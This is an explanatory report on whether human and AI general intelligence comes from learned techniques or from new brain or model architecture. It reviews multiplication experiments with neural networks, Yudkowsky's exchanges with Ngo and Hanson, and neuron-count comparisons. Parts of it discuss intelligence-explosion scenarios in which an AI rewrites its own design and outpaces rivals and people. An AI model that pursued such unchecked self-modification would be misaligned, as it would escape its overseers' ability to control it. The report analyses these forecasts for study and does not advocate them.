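# Cognitive "add-ons" versus new brainware: can general intelligence improve quickly without a new architecture?

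## What are brainware and cognitive add-ons?

A mind can become more capable in two broad ways. It can acquire a better way to use its existing equipment, as a child does by learning long multiplication on paper. The child gains this ability within a school year and keeps the same brain. The equipment itself can also change, as it did over the millions of years in which human ancestors evolved a larger cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles much of perception, language and planning. Schooling could not have given an early hominin (a member of the human branch of the ape family) the cortex of a modern person.

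Brainware, a word the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has used in arguments about how fast AI could improve, is a mind's built-in design, meaning its inherited structures and algorithms rather than what it learns or the tools it uses. A cognitive technique, or add-on, is a way of thinking that an existing mind or model can adopt without changing its built-in design. The distinction matters for forecasting. If the breadth of human intelligence came mostly from techniques, AI systems might gain similar breadth fairly soon with existing designs. If it came mostly from new brainware, somebody may first have to find a new design, and it is hard to say how long that would take.

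Long multiplication is a good example of a technique because each step is easy. *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, a 1986 chapter on how neural networks might account for human thinking, uses the problem 343 × 822. Few people, if any, can see the answer at a glance, the way a chess expert sees a good move. But anyone who has been to school can write one number above the other and see that a 6 goes below the 3 and the 2. Once the 6 is on the page, they can see what to do next. The brain recognises one familiar pattern at a time, and the paper holds the results. The chapter suggests that much of human logic and science also works by turning problems people are bad at into a series of problems they are good at. It presents this idea as speculative, though it is hard to doubt in the case of multiplication.

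### Brains and networks

A brain computes with neurons, cells that pass signals to one another across connections whose strength changes with experience. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the usual figure of 86 billion neurons for a human, about 16 billion of them in the cortex. Both numbers are uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) puts the range for the whole brain at 61 to 99 billion, and three separate counts of the cortex gave averages from about 10 to 21 billion.

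Artificial neural networks are loosely based on this. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on a signal. A network's architecture is its fixed plan, meaning the kinds of layers it has and how they connect, but not its size or weights. Most current language models use the transformer architecture, in which a mechanism called attention lets each position in a text draw on information from earlier positions.

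Training sets the weights. A program repeatedly shows the network an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. A language model trained only to predict text is called a base model. Developers usually train it further. They may fine-tune it on examples of the output they want, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

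A finished model generates text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The network processes the text so far in a single pass through its layers and gives a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. The weights do not change during this process. Because the number of layers is fixed, each pass allows only a fixed number of computing steps in sequence. This limit matters in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026). A model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer, called a chain of thought, can read them back and so carry out more steps in sequence, much as the child does by using paper.

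### Four places where a mind can change

A mind can improve through changes to its built-in design, its size, what it has learned, or the procedures and tools it uses. Multiplication by machines provides an example of each.

A human example of design is the six-layered neocortex, which other mammals share and reptiles lack. Whether anything comparable separates people from chimpanzees is disputed. A machine example comes from Wei, who laid out two binary numbers as a grid in which each cell holds the product of one digit from each number. Long multiplication then needs only moves between neighbouring cells. The products slide diagonally to the column that collects them by place value, and carries pass to the next cell. A cellular automaton, here a small network that applies one local rule to every cell repeatedly, learned the procedure with 321 weights. Trained on numbers of two to six binary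 digits, it made no errors in any test up to 4,096 digits. Five other networks, including transformers, were trained the same way on the same grid. They learned the single step perfectly but failed completely on longer numbers because they could not repeat it stably. Wei chose the grid with the algorithm in mind, so a good part of the solution came from the designer. But since the grid and training were the same for every network, the difference in results came from the architecture.

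Size is a separate matter. The human cortex has about twice as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's, by the averages in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass and proportions expected of a primate with that many neurons. By cell counts, then, it looks like a large primate brain of the ordinary kind, although cell counts cannot rule out differences in wiring. For artificial networks, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) reports that a two-layer transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers got fewer than 1% of the products right, and that a twelve-layer version did no better. Size may still help at a larger scale, since the paper also cites another team's model with two billion weights, whose accuracy levelled off at 95%.

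Bai and colleagues' next experiment is an example of learning, comparable to a child memorising the times table. They returned to the two-layer transformer and added worked steps to its training examples, so that 12 × 34 came with the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer. Then, round by round, they removed steps from the start of the working until only the question and answer remained. With the same architecture, the network now scored 100% without writing any steps. Its attention had formed a kind of tree, which stored the products of digit pairs at earlier positions and retrieved them to compute the digits of the answer. The network with ordinary training had learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the ones in the middle.

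Procedures and tools are the remaining place. They include the child's pencil and paper and the calculator program that a language model can call. The software around an AI model that gives it prompts, memory, tools and repeated attempts is called the harness. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that multiply long numbers correctly may be relying on tools.

### A test for add-ons

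As a working test, an improvement counts as an add-on if the existing system could acquire it without a change to its design. Multiplication on paper and calculators are both add-ons. The neocortex is brainware, since no reptile can learn one. Wei's automaton is also brainware when it is built into a system's design, although a transformer could in principle write out the same grid and follow the same rule in text, which would be a technique rather than new brainware.

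The test is less clear-cut for a technique that training has put into the weights. Bai and colleagues changed their network's weights but not its architecture, so the improvement passes. People do something similar. According to *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, they learn to multiply on paper and later multiply mentally by imagining the paper. It would be odd to say that the procedure stopped being a technique when they learned to do it in their heads.

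A model's weights could be classed as learned or as brainware. The long training of a base model may do for a network much of what evolution did for the human brain, which would make the weights brainware, or it may be more like an extremely long education. The analogy probably cannot settle this, so this report uses a convention in which the architecture is the design, the weights are learned, and the "existing system" is a model that has already been trained. Training a base model from random weights is therefore not an add-on, because there is no mind yet to add to.

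A larger network with the same plan is neither a technique nor a new architecture, since the existing network cannot gain layers through instruction or practice, and the plan has not changed. The same is true of the larger cortex in the opening example. It is inherited, and in that sense part of the brainware, but it need not involve any new structure. Evidence that people needed bigger brains would therefore count against the idea that techniques explain the whole improvement, but it would not show that new structures explain the rest.

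A technique can also pass the test, requiring no change to a person's brainware, and still depend heavily on the brainware people already have. Giving a chimpanzee a pencil does not enable it to do written arithmetic. *Schemata and Sequential Thought* names three abilities that people need for reasoning on paper: recognising patterns, anticipating the results of actions, and arranging the environment so that it represents something. On this account, the third ability sets human intellectual achievements apart from those of other animals.

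Tools make it harder to tell how much of a system's performance to credit to the model. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind for comparing AI systems with people, recommend testing the whole system, including the harness, because developers often do not disclose the parts and the parts may be hard to separate. They acknowledge that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Their remedy is to give the human test-takers the same tools. This makes the comparison fair but does not measure the add-on's effect, which requires testing the same model with and without the harness.

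### Performance and generality

So far, "more capable" has covered both performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task, and generality is the range of different and unfamiliar problems that a mind can learn to solve. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, describes them as depth and breadth. Wei's automaton multiplies enormous numbers without error but does nothing else, so it has depth and almost no breadth.

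François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains why it is easy to mistake performance for generality. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using a general ability that could also be used to learn many other skills. We can't infer the same ability from a chess program's skill, because its programmers may have done all the learning. Chollet instead grades systems by how far they can generalize beyond what they and their developers have encountered. A system with local generalization can handle new cases of a familiar task, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalization covers unforeseen situations across a category of tasks; a household robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen would have it. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with familiar ones, and Chollet reserves the word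 "generality" for this ability across the range of human experience.

Adding more tasks to a test does not by itself solve the problem, because developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare for each one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related complaint that a result is only as general as the task set, and that whoever makes the claim chooses the set. The same paper gives the best reply, which is pragmatic. If a system does expert-grade work across a wide range of paid jobs, holding out for some further kind of generality looks like metaphysics. That seems right for questions about the economy, but it is weaker for questions about minds, which turn on how a system copes with problems nobody prepared it for.

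Overall scores make the distinction even harder to see. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts human psychological tests to ten cognitive domains and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%, where 100% would match a well-educated adult. The total can rise because a model improved at what it already did well or because it filled a gap, and only the separate domain scores show which. GPT-5 still had a serious gap in long-term memory storage.

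An add-on should be judged by its transfer, meaning how much it improves performance on tasks other than those practised. The column layout of long multiplication probably transfers to very little, but the habit behind it, putting a problem into a form that can be solved in small visible steps, also helps with syllogisms, engineering and much of science. Add-ons can explain general intelligence only if they are techniques as broad as that habit.

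### What "quickly" could mean

The human brain grew fast by evolutionary standards. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a volume of about 350 ml for the earliest hominin brains and an average of 1,499 ml for those late in the Old Stone Age, a fourfold increase in about seven million years. Researchers disagree about how this growth happened. That paper describes an uneven expansion with repeated standstills and casts doubt on the idea that processes within species drove it. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the increase happened within single species, and that it sped up in the more recent ones.

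*Schemata and Sequential Thought* points out that new ways of representing problems are hard to invent and usually grow out of older ones over long periods of history. Once such a technique exists, schools pass it on in a few years, so people can take it up very quickly even though it was slow to invent.

In AI, the interval is the months between one model and the next, such as the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers can compare techniques on this scale by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) would have to grow to match a technique's improvement. A technique with a gain of ten improves a model as much as using ten times the training compute.

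The difference in speed between adopting a new design and adopting a new technique is also much smaller for machines than for people. A species cannot replace its cortex within a generation, but an engineer can rewrite an architecture in an afternoon, and Wei's automaton learned its rule in 15 seconds. For a large model, most of the computation comes after the redesign, because a new architecture generally has to learn its weights from the beginning, while a technique can start from existing weights.

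## What has Yudkowsky claimed?

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is associated with the view that human general intelligence came from added cognitive techniques rather than new brain structures. A passage in which he says this outright is hard to find, so the claim is better treated as an interpretation of several of his remarks, mostly from 2021. Some of his other remarks that year count against it.

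In late 2021 Yudkowsky held a series of online conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who doubted several of his conclusions, and deliberately avoided giving his full account of what separates people from chimpanzees. He later told Ngo that a correct theory of general intelligence would be dangerous to publish, while an argument from an incorrect theory would prove nothing. The first transcript by Ngo and Yudkowsky also opens with a request that nobody summarise him by naming his "main" idea, since what he argues depends on where the other person is stuck, which makes it risky to infer a general theory from his replies.

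His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has an online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*, that lists some topics from the chapter on humanity's special power: what intelligence is, whether machines can become smarter than people, and whether there is a ceiling on how smart something can get. The list does not include the choice between techniques and brain structures.

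### The passages behind the claim

Yudkowsky came closest to addressing this question in a story about human evolution, which he told in his September 2021 conversations with Ngo. In the story, early rises in intelligence may have come from something as narrow as sexual selection for neatly chipped handaxes. At some point our ancestors became clever enough that outwitting one another brought large advantages, and selection for scheming became intense. Modeling a rival's thinking helps to outwit them, and an ancestor that could model other minds could also model its own. Yudkowsky thought that this reflectivity contributed greatly to making human intelligence general. Both the selection criterion (reproductive success) and the environment (the savannah) stay the same throughout the story.

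Using the ability to predict rivals on one's own mind looks much like an add-on, because it reuses equipment the brain already has. Someone who notices that they keep forgetting the carried digit, and starts writing it down, is doing a small version of this. But the earlier steps were ordinary brain evolution. Yudkowsky called them cumulative optimization of brains, and said that selection for handaxes and scheming favored the same genes that now let people build nuclear power plants. On his account, a technique may have completed the change, but only after the necessary brainware had evolved.

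Yudkowsky recalled telling the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a 2008 debate, that it was something of a hint that people have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". People design cars with brain structures that evolved for other purposes. This is good evidence against a separate brain structure for every skill, but much weaker evidence against a single new structure that helps with all of them, which is the possibility at issue here.

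Yudkowsky's remarks on science come closest to describing a technique in the sense used here. When he and Ngo discussed, in the later conversation, why large research budgets often produce little real progress, he said he thought the real method of science passes from mentor to student in rare lineages, so a country without them cannot simply buy it. An apprentice who learns the method still has the same brain. Yudkowsky also thought that many people at the 10th percentile of intelligence could learn to multiply six-digit numbers if someone paid them enough as adults. But he suspected that people in the bottom tenth alone might have taken a very long time to invent science, or might never have done it. This suggests that the technique can be taught, but that inventing it, at least, depended on unusually able brains.

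Several other remarks point towards brainware. Ngo asked how Yudkowsky's account dealt with people who reason badly because they grew up without culture. Yudkowsky replied that human genes assume the presence of culture, so a child who grows up without it is like a machine missing a part it was designed to have. He did not say that generality is mostly a set of learned techniques, though the question gave him a natural opportunity to. He also described the ability to search through imagined plans as one of the rules that evolution built into animals, alongside learning from success and failure. An inherited rule for planning counts as brainware under the working test for add-ons. Explicit searching of this kind was part of his explanation of why people have spaceships and cats do not.

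Some people who know his work well have also read him this way. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo expected Yudkowsky to argue that humans had gone through a sharp transition in their underlying cognitive algorithms, a view Ngo thought unlikely. Others have placed the Yudkowsky of about 2009 among those who explain human abilities by a unique advance in the brain's architecture, rather than by culture and a larger brain. These are other people's interpretations, but they are the opposite of the add-on claim, and it would be odd for so many careful readers to misread him if he had plainly stated that claim.

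### How the view developed

Yudkowsky's earliest account, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), is also his most detailed about structure. It describes general intelligence as a large system of specialised processes that depend on one another, and divides that system into five levels. Roughly, code is the basic machinery, sensory modalities such as vision process input from the senses, concepts abstract from that input, thoughts combine concepts, and deliberation strings thoughts together to solve a problem.

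The paper follows the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who see the mind as a collection of evolved mechanisms rather than a blank general learner that culture fills in. This view doesn't favour the add-on claim, but the paper's five-level scheme does have a place for techniques. Long multiplication, for example, is a way of organising deliberation that a person can learn without any change to the levels underneath. Better deliberation might explain most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans, but only if chimpanzees already had the lower levels in nearly human form. The scheme alone doesn't establish whether they did.

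In 2008 Yudkowsky predicted that "the intelligence explosion will run on brainware rewrites" and, to a lesser extent, on better hardware. In an intelligence explosion, an AI improves its own design, becomes better at making improvements, and so on. Yudkowsky was arguing with Hanson about whether this might happen. Hanson had been comparing such improvements to ordinary innovation, and Yudkowsky was surprised that anyone would treat the computer mouse, invented by the engineer Douglas Engelbart, as the same kind of thing as a bigger prefrontal cortex.

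However, he did not think that more brain was automatically better. In another essay from around that time, he discussed Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which much of the brain is smaller than usual but the frontal areas are relatively spared. People with the condition tend to be talkative and very sociable, but have trouble with some other abilities. Yudkowsky used it to warn against assuming that because evolution enlarged the frontal cortex on the way from chimpanzees to people, enlarging it further would be better still. On this view, brainware includes the balance between the brain's parts as well as their size.

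The 2013 argument from evolution is more economic. In *New report*, his summary of a long paper called "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky read the growth of hominin brains as evidence that extra brain had brought increasing returns in fitness. The reasoning is easiest to see with a little notation. Let *B(s)* be the reproductive benefit of a brain of size *s*, and *C(s)* its cost in energy, difficult births and so on. Selection favours a larger brain as long as the benefit of the next small increase exceeds its cost:

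*B′(s) > C′(s)*

Over evolutionary time, brains stop growing when the drawbacks of an extra millilitre equal its benefits. Hominin brains grew about fourfold, so that stopping point must have moved a long way. Either the drawbacks of an extra millilitre shrank or its benefits grew. Yudkowsky thought the benefits grew, "presumably due to improved brain wiring algorithms".

This fits badly with the add-on claim, since a better wiring algorithm is brainware by any ordinary definition. But it is only a presumption, and his story from 2021 gives a different explanation. If your rivals are becoming better schemers, a little more brain is worth more to you even if nobody's wiring has improved. Learned techniques could have had the same effect, because a brain that can learn toolmaking from others gains more from extra memory than one that has to discover everything alone. The increase in brain size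 is consistent with all three explanations.

### Does the 2008 remark conflict with the add-on claim?

The remark about brainware rewrites concerns AI systems that have already started to improve themselves, not how people became general or how AI would first reach a human level. When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the 2008 debate in September 2021, Yudkowsky said he had always presented self-improvement as a way for AI to go much further once it was capable enough, not as the way it would first reach human-level generality.

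If that is right, someone could consistently expect techniques to matter up to one point and redesign to matter after it. People cannot rewrite their cortex, so techniques were their only way to improve quickly. An AI with access to its own code could also improve its brainware, and might gain more from that.

But the rest of the 2008 comment makes this reconciliation less convincing. Yudkowsky contrasted a tool with a bigger prefrontal cortex to show how much more powerful changes in brainware are. Someone who thought that people had outstripped chimpanzees mainly by learning better techniques would be unlikely to choose that example. He also noted that a person cannot adopt an improved cortical algorithm off the shelf, which is what distinguishes brainware from an add-on. So the 2008 prediction about AI is compatible with the add-on claim, but the view of human evolution behind it mostly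 conflicts with that claim.

In 2021, Yudkowsky said that the mathematician John von Neumann could probably start an intelligence explosion if he could think very fast, read his own source code and test modified copies of himself. This imaginary von Neumann starts with ordinary human generality. Two of his three advantages involve changing his design, and the third is speed. Yudkowsky granted that a person's existing way of thinking might be a sufficient starting point, but he didn't say how much of it von Neumann had learned.

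### Adding layers

By 2021 the most impressive language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. It was a transformer much larger than its predecessors. Yudkowsky called the strategy of building still larger transformers "Stack More Layers", and told Ngo he suspected it would not lead to true general intelligence by itself.

His explanation was that GPT-3 relied on a very large number of memorised, shallow patterns, and that training had not reached what he called deep problem-solving patterns, meaning ways of thinking that work across many problems because those problems share a structure. In the later conversation he granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for people who expected more from scaling, but it did not convince him that a similar model with 300 trillion weights, trained on 10 trillion samples, would match human performance.

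This may have been a prediction that AI needs a new architecture. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said that architectures that struggle to use more computation are likely to need better replacements for that reason. He had also contrasted GPT-3 with more complex DeepMind systems, such as the game-playing program MuZero. An operator can set MuZero to search further ahead, which improves its play without changing the network. GPT-3 had no equivalent setting, and Yudkowsky expected that dangerous general AI would have one.

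A deeper search does not necessarily require a new architecture, however. In discussing mathematics, Yudkowsky suggested that a GPT-like mathematician would need an outer framework to direct its search, similar to the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. AlphaZero's search procedure explores possible moves using a network's evaluations of positions. Developers who put a search procedure around a finished language model are extending its harness, which meets the test for an add-on. AlphaZero itself is a less clear example, because its network learned with the search running from the start. A chain of thought also lets an existing transformer take more sequential steps without adding layers.

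"Not just more layers" could mean at least three things: a different architecture, different training, or a technique for using the model. Yudkowsky declined to say which he had in mind, because he thought anyone with a good idea about the missing ingredient should keep quiet about it. His forecast is therefore compatible with the add-on claim but doesn't support it. The forecast is also hard to test against later models, because developers have added further training and new ways of using models while also making them larger.

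### The argument as numbered premises

The argument that people have in mind when they connect Yudkowsky with add-ons can be written like this:

1. (Brains) People can learn a much wider range of unfamiliar tasks than chimpanzees can.
2. (Brains) Natural selection did not produce this range by rewarding success on all those tasks.
3. (Brains) It rewarded a smaller set of abilities, such as toolmaking and modelling rivals, which turned out to be useful for many other things.
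4. (Brains) Most of the gain in generality then came from new techniques for using these abilities, and little of it from new brain structures.
5. (AI) Existing AI architectures can support comparable abilities.
6. (AI) Developers can add techniques to a trained model much faster than they can find and train a new architecture.
7. (AI, the conclusion) AI could therefore reach human-like generality quickly without a new architecture.

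Yudkowsky clearly accepted the first three. He acknowledged that human generality has limits, and said in a 2023 interview that fully general minds would be as good at programming as at running or throwing. But he thought people were much more general than chimpanzees, and saw little outward sign that natural selection had achieved this by training them on a much wider range of environments. For example, it had not selected them for flying into space.

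He also agreed with Ngo's suggestion about why selection might have favoured broad learning. The genome is too small to pass on everything a parent knows, so every child has to relearn much of it. Brains that can do this will also cope better with problems their ancestors never faced. This explains how evolution could produce generality without selecting for it directly, but the generality would still be a feature of inherited learning machinery.

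The add-on claim depends on the fourth premise, which Yudkowsky did not assert. At most, he suggested that an ability to model others could be reused on oneself. A remark he made to Ngo in the second conversation suggests how he might have filled the gap. He said that the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple, meaning that the structure that makes its behaviour work is much smaller than the brain itself, and that simple structures can generalize very widely. Such a structure could be a learned way of thinking. It could equally be a small inherited improvement that affects everything the brain does, which would be brainware with unusually broad effects. The second reading seems more natural because his surrounding comments are about what evolution optimised.

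The step from brains to AI needs its own argument. During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky compared the arrival of AI with the arrival of human intelligence, but said he chose the comparison partly to show how surprising such changes can be. He did not expect the two events to be closely alike. In 2021 he described GPT-3 as very unlike what natural selection had built. So the fourth premise could be true of people even if the fifth was false of transformers. An ape with the right social abilities might have needed only a few good techniques, while a language model lacked the abilities those techniques depend on.

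If human generality did require new brain structures, the fourth premise would be false and the argument from human evolution would fail. The conclusion about AI could still be correct, because training might have given a transformer the equivalent of those structures, and techniques could then take it the rest of the way. Evidence about brains can therefore make the conclusion more or less plausible but cannot settle it. The fifth premise needs evidence from AI systems. In 2021, this was the premise Yudkowsky seemed to doubt most, at least for larger transformers with nothing else added.

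### Hanson's reply

The exchange with Hanson began on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also includes a live debate from June 2011 and a 2014 post by Hanson. "Foom" was their word for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities.

Hanson's central reply was that a mind's content and resources matter more than its architecture. Content is the facts, skills, and methods for particular kinds of problem that a mind has acquired. Resources include hardware and the labour of everyone who contributes. On this view, an AI with an excellent design but little content is like a bright newborn. It has to learn one area after another, and improving in one will often do little for the rest. No single discovery about architecture could then take it past the combined abilities of everyone else, because those abilities depend mostly on a huge number of separate pieces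 of content.

He also offered an explanation for why human evolution looked so different from this. When human ancestors developed an important brain innovation, chimpanzees could not copy it because useful genes rarely cross between species, so it could spread only if its owners did. Among people, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation. Differences of language and culture slow this down, but enough still spreads to limit the first innovator's advantage. Hanson asked what would stop the same thing from happening with AI. If one system found a better method, others would presumably copy it, and even a system that did not share human values might do better by trading than by fighting.

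In the book of their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky illustrate the same worry with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its founders ask for investment, saying that their costs will soon fall so low that they can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of doing this. Many firms use their own tools to make better tools, and none has taken over the world economy, so anyone who predicts that an AI project will do so ought to explain what makes it different.

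Many techniques are a kind of learned content, so Hanson's position is closer than Yudkowsky's to the idea that capable minds depend on what they have acquired rather than on their built-in design (although he accepted that early humans had benefited from innovations in the brain). But Hanson expected content to take a long time to accumulate, while Yudkowsky expected rapid progress from better brainware. The claim that AI could become general quickly through add-ons combines something like Hanson's view of what matters with Yudkowsky's view of how fast it could happen. Holding both views requires believing that some techniques are broad enough to help almost everywhere, because a long list of narrow ones would accumulate slowly, as Hanson expected.

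### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky answered the UberTool question by saying that the company would need to do something on the same order as the invention of animal brains or human brains. He said an ordinary improvement in tools would not be enough, even if it fed back into further improvements. He therefore agreed with Hanson that most self-improving businesses are no cause for alarm. They disagreed about whether changing the design of a mind belongs in the same category, and Yudkowsky thought that general ideas about productivity did not capture what was special about it.

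Yudkowsky allowed that several AIs might share improved brainware and hardware with one another, though he thought such an economy unlikely. He argued that people would still be left out, because a person can buy a mouse and be using it within a minute but has no way to install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. The barrier between AIs and people would then be similar to the one between people and chimpanzees.

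This is a good answer about people. But Hanson also pressed the question of why one AI should pull far ahead of the rest, and the reply about human brains does not help much there. For add-ons in particular, Hanson's point about copying seems stronger, because a technique that works on one language model may well work on another, and anyone who has read a description of it can try it.

Yudkowsky answered the point about content by hinting that humans have no Car Design Cortex. If people can design cars without inheriting a brain module for cars or evolving to design them, some of their ability must carry over from elsewhere. Hanson could accept this and still insist that engineers spend years learning about engines. The dispute is over the relative importance of a general ability to learn and a great deal of content. The example cannot settle it, because a car designer needs both, and the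 final product is weak evidence of which was harder to acquire.

### How the 2008 positions held up

In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the question that divided him from Hanson in their debate. By his account, Hanson had expected AI to need training in many specific areas, with little carry-over between them, so something like GPT-3 should not have existed. GPT-3 had learned from general text and could do many different tasks. It also used a simpler architecture than Yudkowsky had thought necessary, and it generalized more widely than he had argued complex architectures would.

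Yudkowsky is judging his own debate here, and his verdict combines two questions that should be judged separately. GPT-3 does seem to support him on whether abilities would carry over between subjects. But it seems to favor Hanson much more on whether the design of a mind matters more than its content and resources. Its architecture was fairly simple, while its training used an enormous amount of human writing, which Hanson could fairly call content, and a great deal of computation, which he could fairly call resources.

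Yudkowsky conceded part of this when he and Ngo discussed what he had missed. He said he had focused on self-improvement because it was the most powerful argument against Hanson, and had overlooked the more boring possibility that developers could make progress simply by using thousands of specialised chips. He maintained that his argument about self-improvement had been sound, but that something else had shaped events first. In the later conversation, he was asked whether he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 what AI would be able to do before it became general, and he could not think of one. He gave more credit to Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who had made something like an advance prediction about scaling.

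Ngo was not satisfied with the distinction between a wrong argument and a correct argument about the wrong subject. He pointed out that anyone who used the 2008 argument to forecast AI was also assuming that nothing else would make it less relevant, and that this assumption had failed. Yudkowsky accepted the point and added that forecasters should learn to state such assumptions explicitly. Ngo seems right. The 2008 argument may survive as a claim about what a sufficiently advanced AI could do, but it directed forecasters' attention to brainware when much of the next decade's progress toward more general AI was going to come from size and training.

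Soares, who was moderating, raised a related objection on Ngo's behalf: the success of deep learning, and of GPT in particular, seemed to be evidence against the idea that intelligence has a deep general core that matters in practice. Yudkowsky's likely response is that GPT-3 had only shallow patterns, so it was not yet the kind of intelligence he meant. He has also treated GPT-3 as a striking case of generalization compared with Hanson's expectations. These two judgments can be reconciled, despite some tension, because a system may generalize more than Hanson expected and still much less than a person does. That makes it important to say how much generalization would count against a deep core, which the 2021 conversations did not do.

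GPT-3 provides only limited evidence about the add-on claim. It showed that a simple architecture could support a wider range of abilities than either man had expected in 2008, but the improvement came mainly from a larger network and more training rather than from a technique added to an existing model.

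## Did human generality need new brain structures?

Yudkowsky's Car Design Cortex example leaves open whether human ancestors gained one new brain structure that helps with everything or inherited a few changes to old ones. The most direct way to look for either is to compare human brains with those of chimpanzees, which, along with bonobos, are our closest living relatives.

### How the two brains compare

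| | Human | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | about 1.5 kg | about 0.4 kg |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion (counted) | 28 billion (predicted) |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | about 16 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| Length of pregnancy | 38 weeks | 35 weeks |

The masses and whole-brain totals come from neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). A gram of brain takes up about a millilitre, so the human brain has three to four times the volume. She gave the cortical figures in a press statement about *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016), a study she directed. The pregnancy lengths come from *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*.

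The chimpanzee total was predicted from brain size, so it isn't evidence for the rule used to predict it. Direct counts from chimpanzees are scarce. *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* covers 742 places across the neocortex, but in only one animal.

*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the difference in brain size mainly to the brain's fast fetal growth continuing into early infancy. Three extra weeks in the womb cannot account for much of it. Humans also have a longer childhood. Very roughly, chimpanzees are grown up by their early teens and people by their late teens. A longer childhood is an inherited change, and so part of the brainware, but it gives the young more time to learn without adding any new structure.

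### Counting neurons

The older way to count neurons is to slice a brain thinly, count the cells in some of the slices under a microscope, and scale up. This is slow, and it can be inaccurate if the samples don't capture how much cell density varies across the brain. Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed an alternative called the isotropic fractionator. *All brains are made of this* describes how researchers cut a preserved brain into its main parts and grind each one up in salty detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei intact in a known volume of liquid. They mix the nuclei evenly, count them in a few small samples, and multiply to estimate the total. A stain for NeuN, a protein that marks neurons, distinguishes them from other cells.

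Counting neurons in ground-up tissue seems to be accurate. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* compared it with counting neurons in slices of a chimpanzee's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. The ground-up samples gave 658 million neurons and the slices gave 695 million, a difference of about 5%.

Cell counts made by grinding up a brain cannot rule out differences in wiring, because the grinding destroys every connection before the counting starts.

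### A large primate brain

Within a group of related mammals, brain mass *M* rises with the number of neurons *N* roughly as a power law:

*M ∝ N^α*

In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), Herculano-Houzel gives the exponent *α* relating brain mass to the number of neurons as 1.55 for rodents and 1.06 for primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another rodent brain is therefore about 35 times as heavy, while the same increase makes a primate brain only about 11 times as heavy. This is because rodent neurons get bigger as the brain gains more of them, and primate neurons hardly do.

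She fitted the primate rule without human data, then used it to predict that a 1.5 kg primate brain would have 93 billion neurons. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) found 86 billion in human brains, which is 8% fewer. A rodent brain of the same weight would have only 12 billion. In *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011) found that the rule also fits gorillas and orangutans. They suggest that great apes have unusually large bodies for their brains, rather than humans having unusually large brains for their bodies.

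The fit is looser for the cortex alone. The rule predicts 25 billion cortical neurons, and the usual human figure is 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel describes this as slightly below expectations, but it is more than a third below. Even the highest of the three averages in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, 21 billion, falls short. This shortfall counts against the view that the human cortex has an exceptional number of neurons for its size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* also reports that some other primates have a higher ratio of cortical neurons to neurons in the rest of the brain, excluding the cerebellum (the densely packed structure at the back that helps to control movement).

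The effect of having three times as many neurons is less clear. Herculano-Houzel suggests that because neurons work in combination, cognitive ability may rise much faster than their number, and may jump when the number passes some threshold. If so, humans could differ dramatically from chimpanzees without any new brain structure. This is speculation, though, and researchers can't test it by counting cells.

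### Association cortex and long-range connections

Some parts of the cortex deal mainly with one sense or with movement. The rest, called association cortex, combines information from many sources. It includes the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which people use for planning among other things. If association cortex had grown out of proportion to the rest of the brain during human evolution, the brain's layout would have changed as well as its size.

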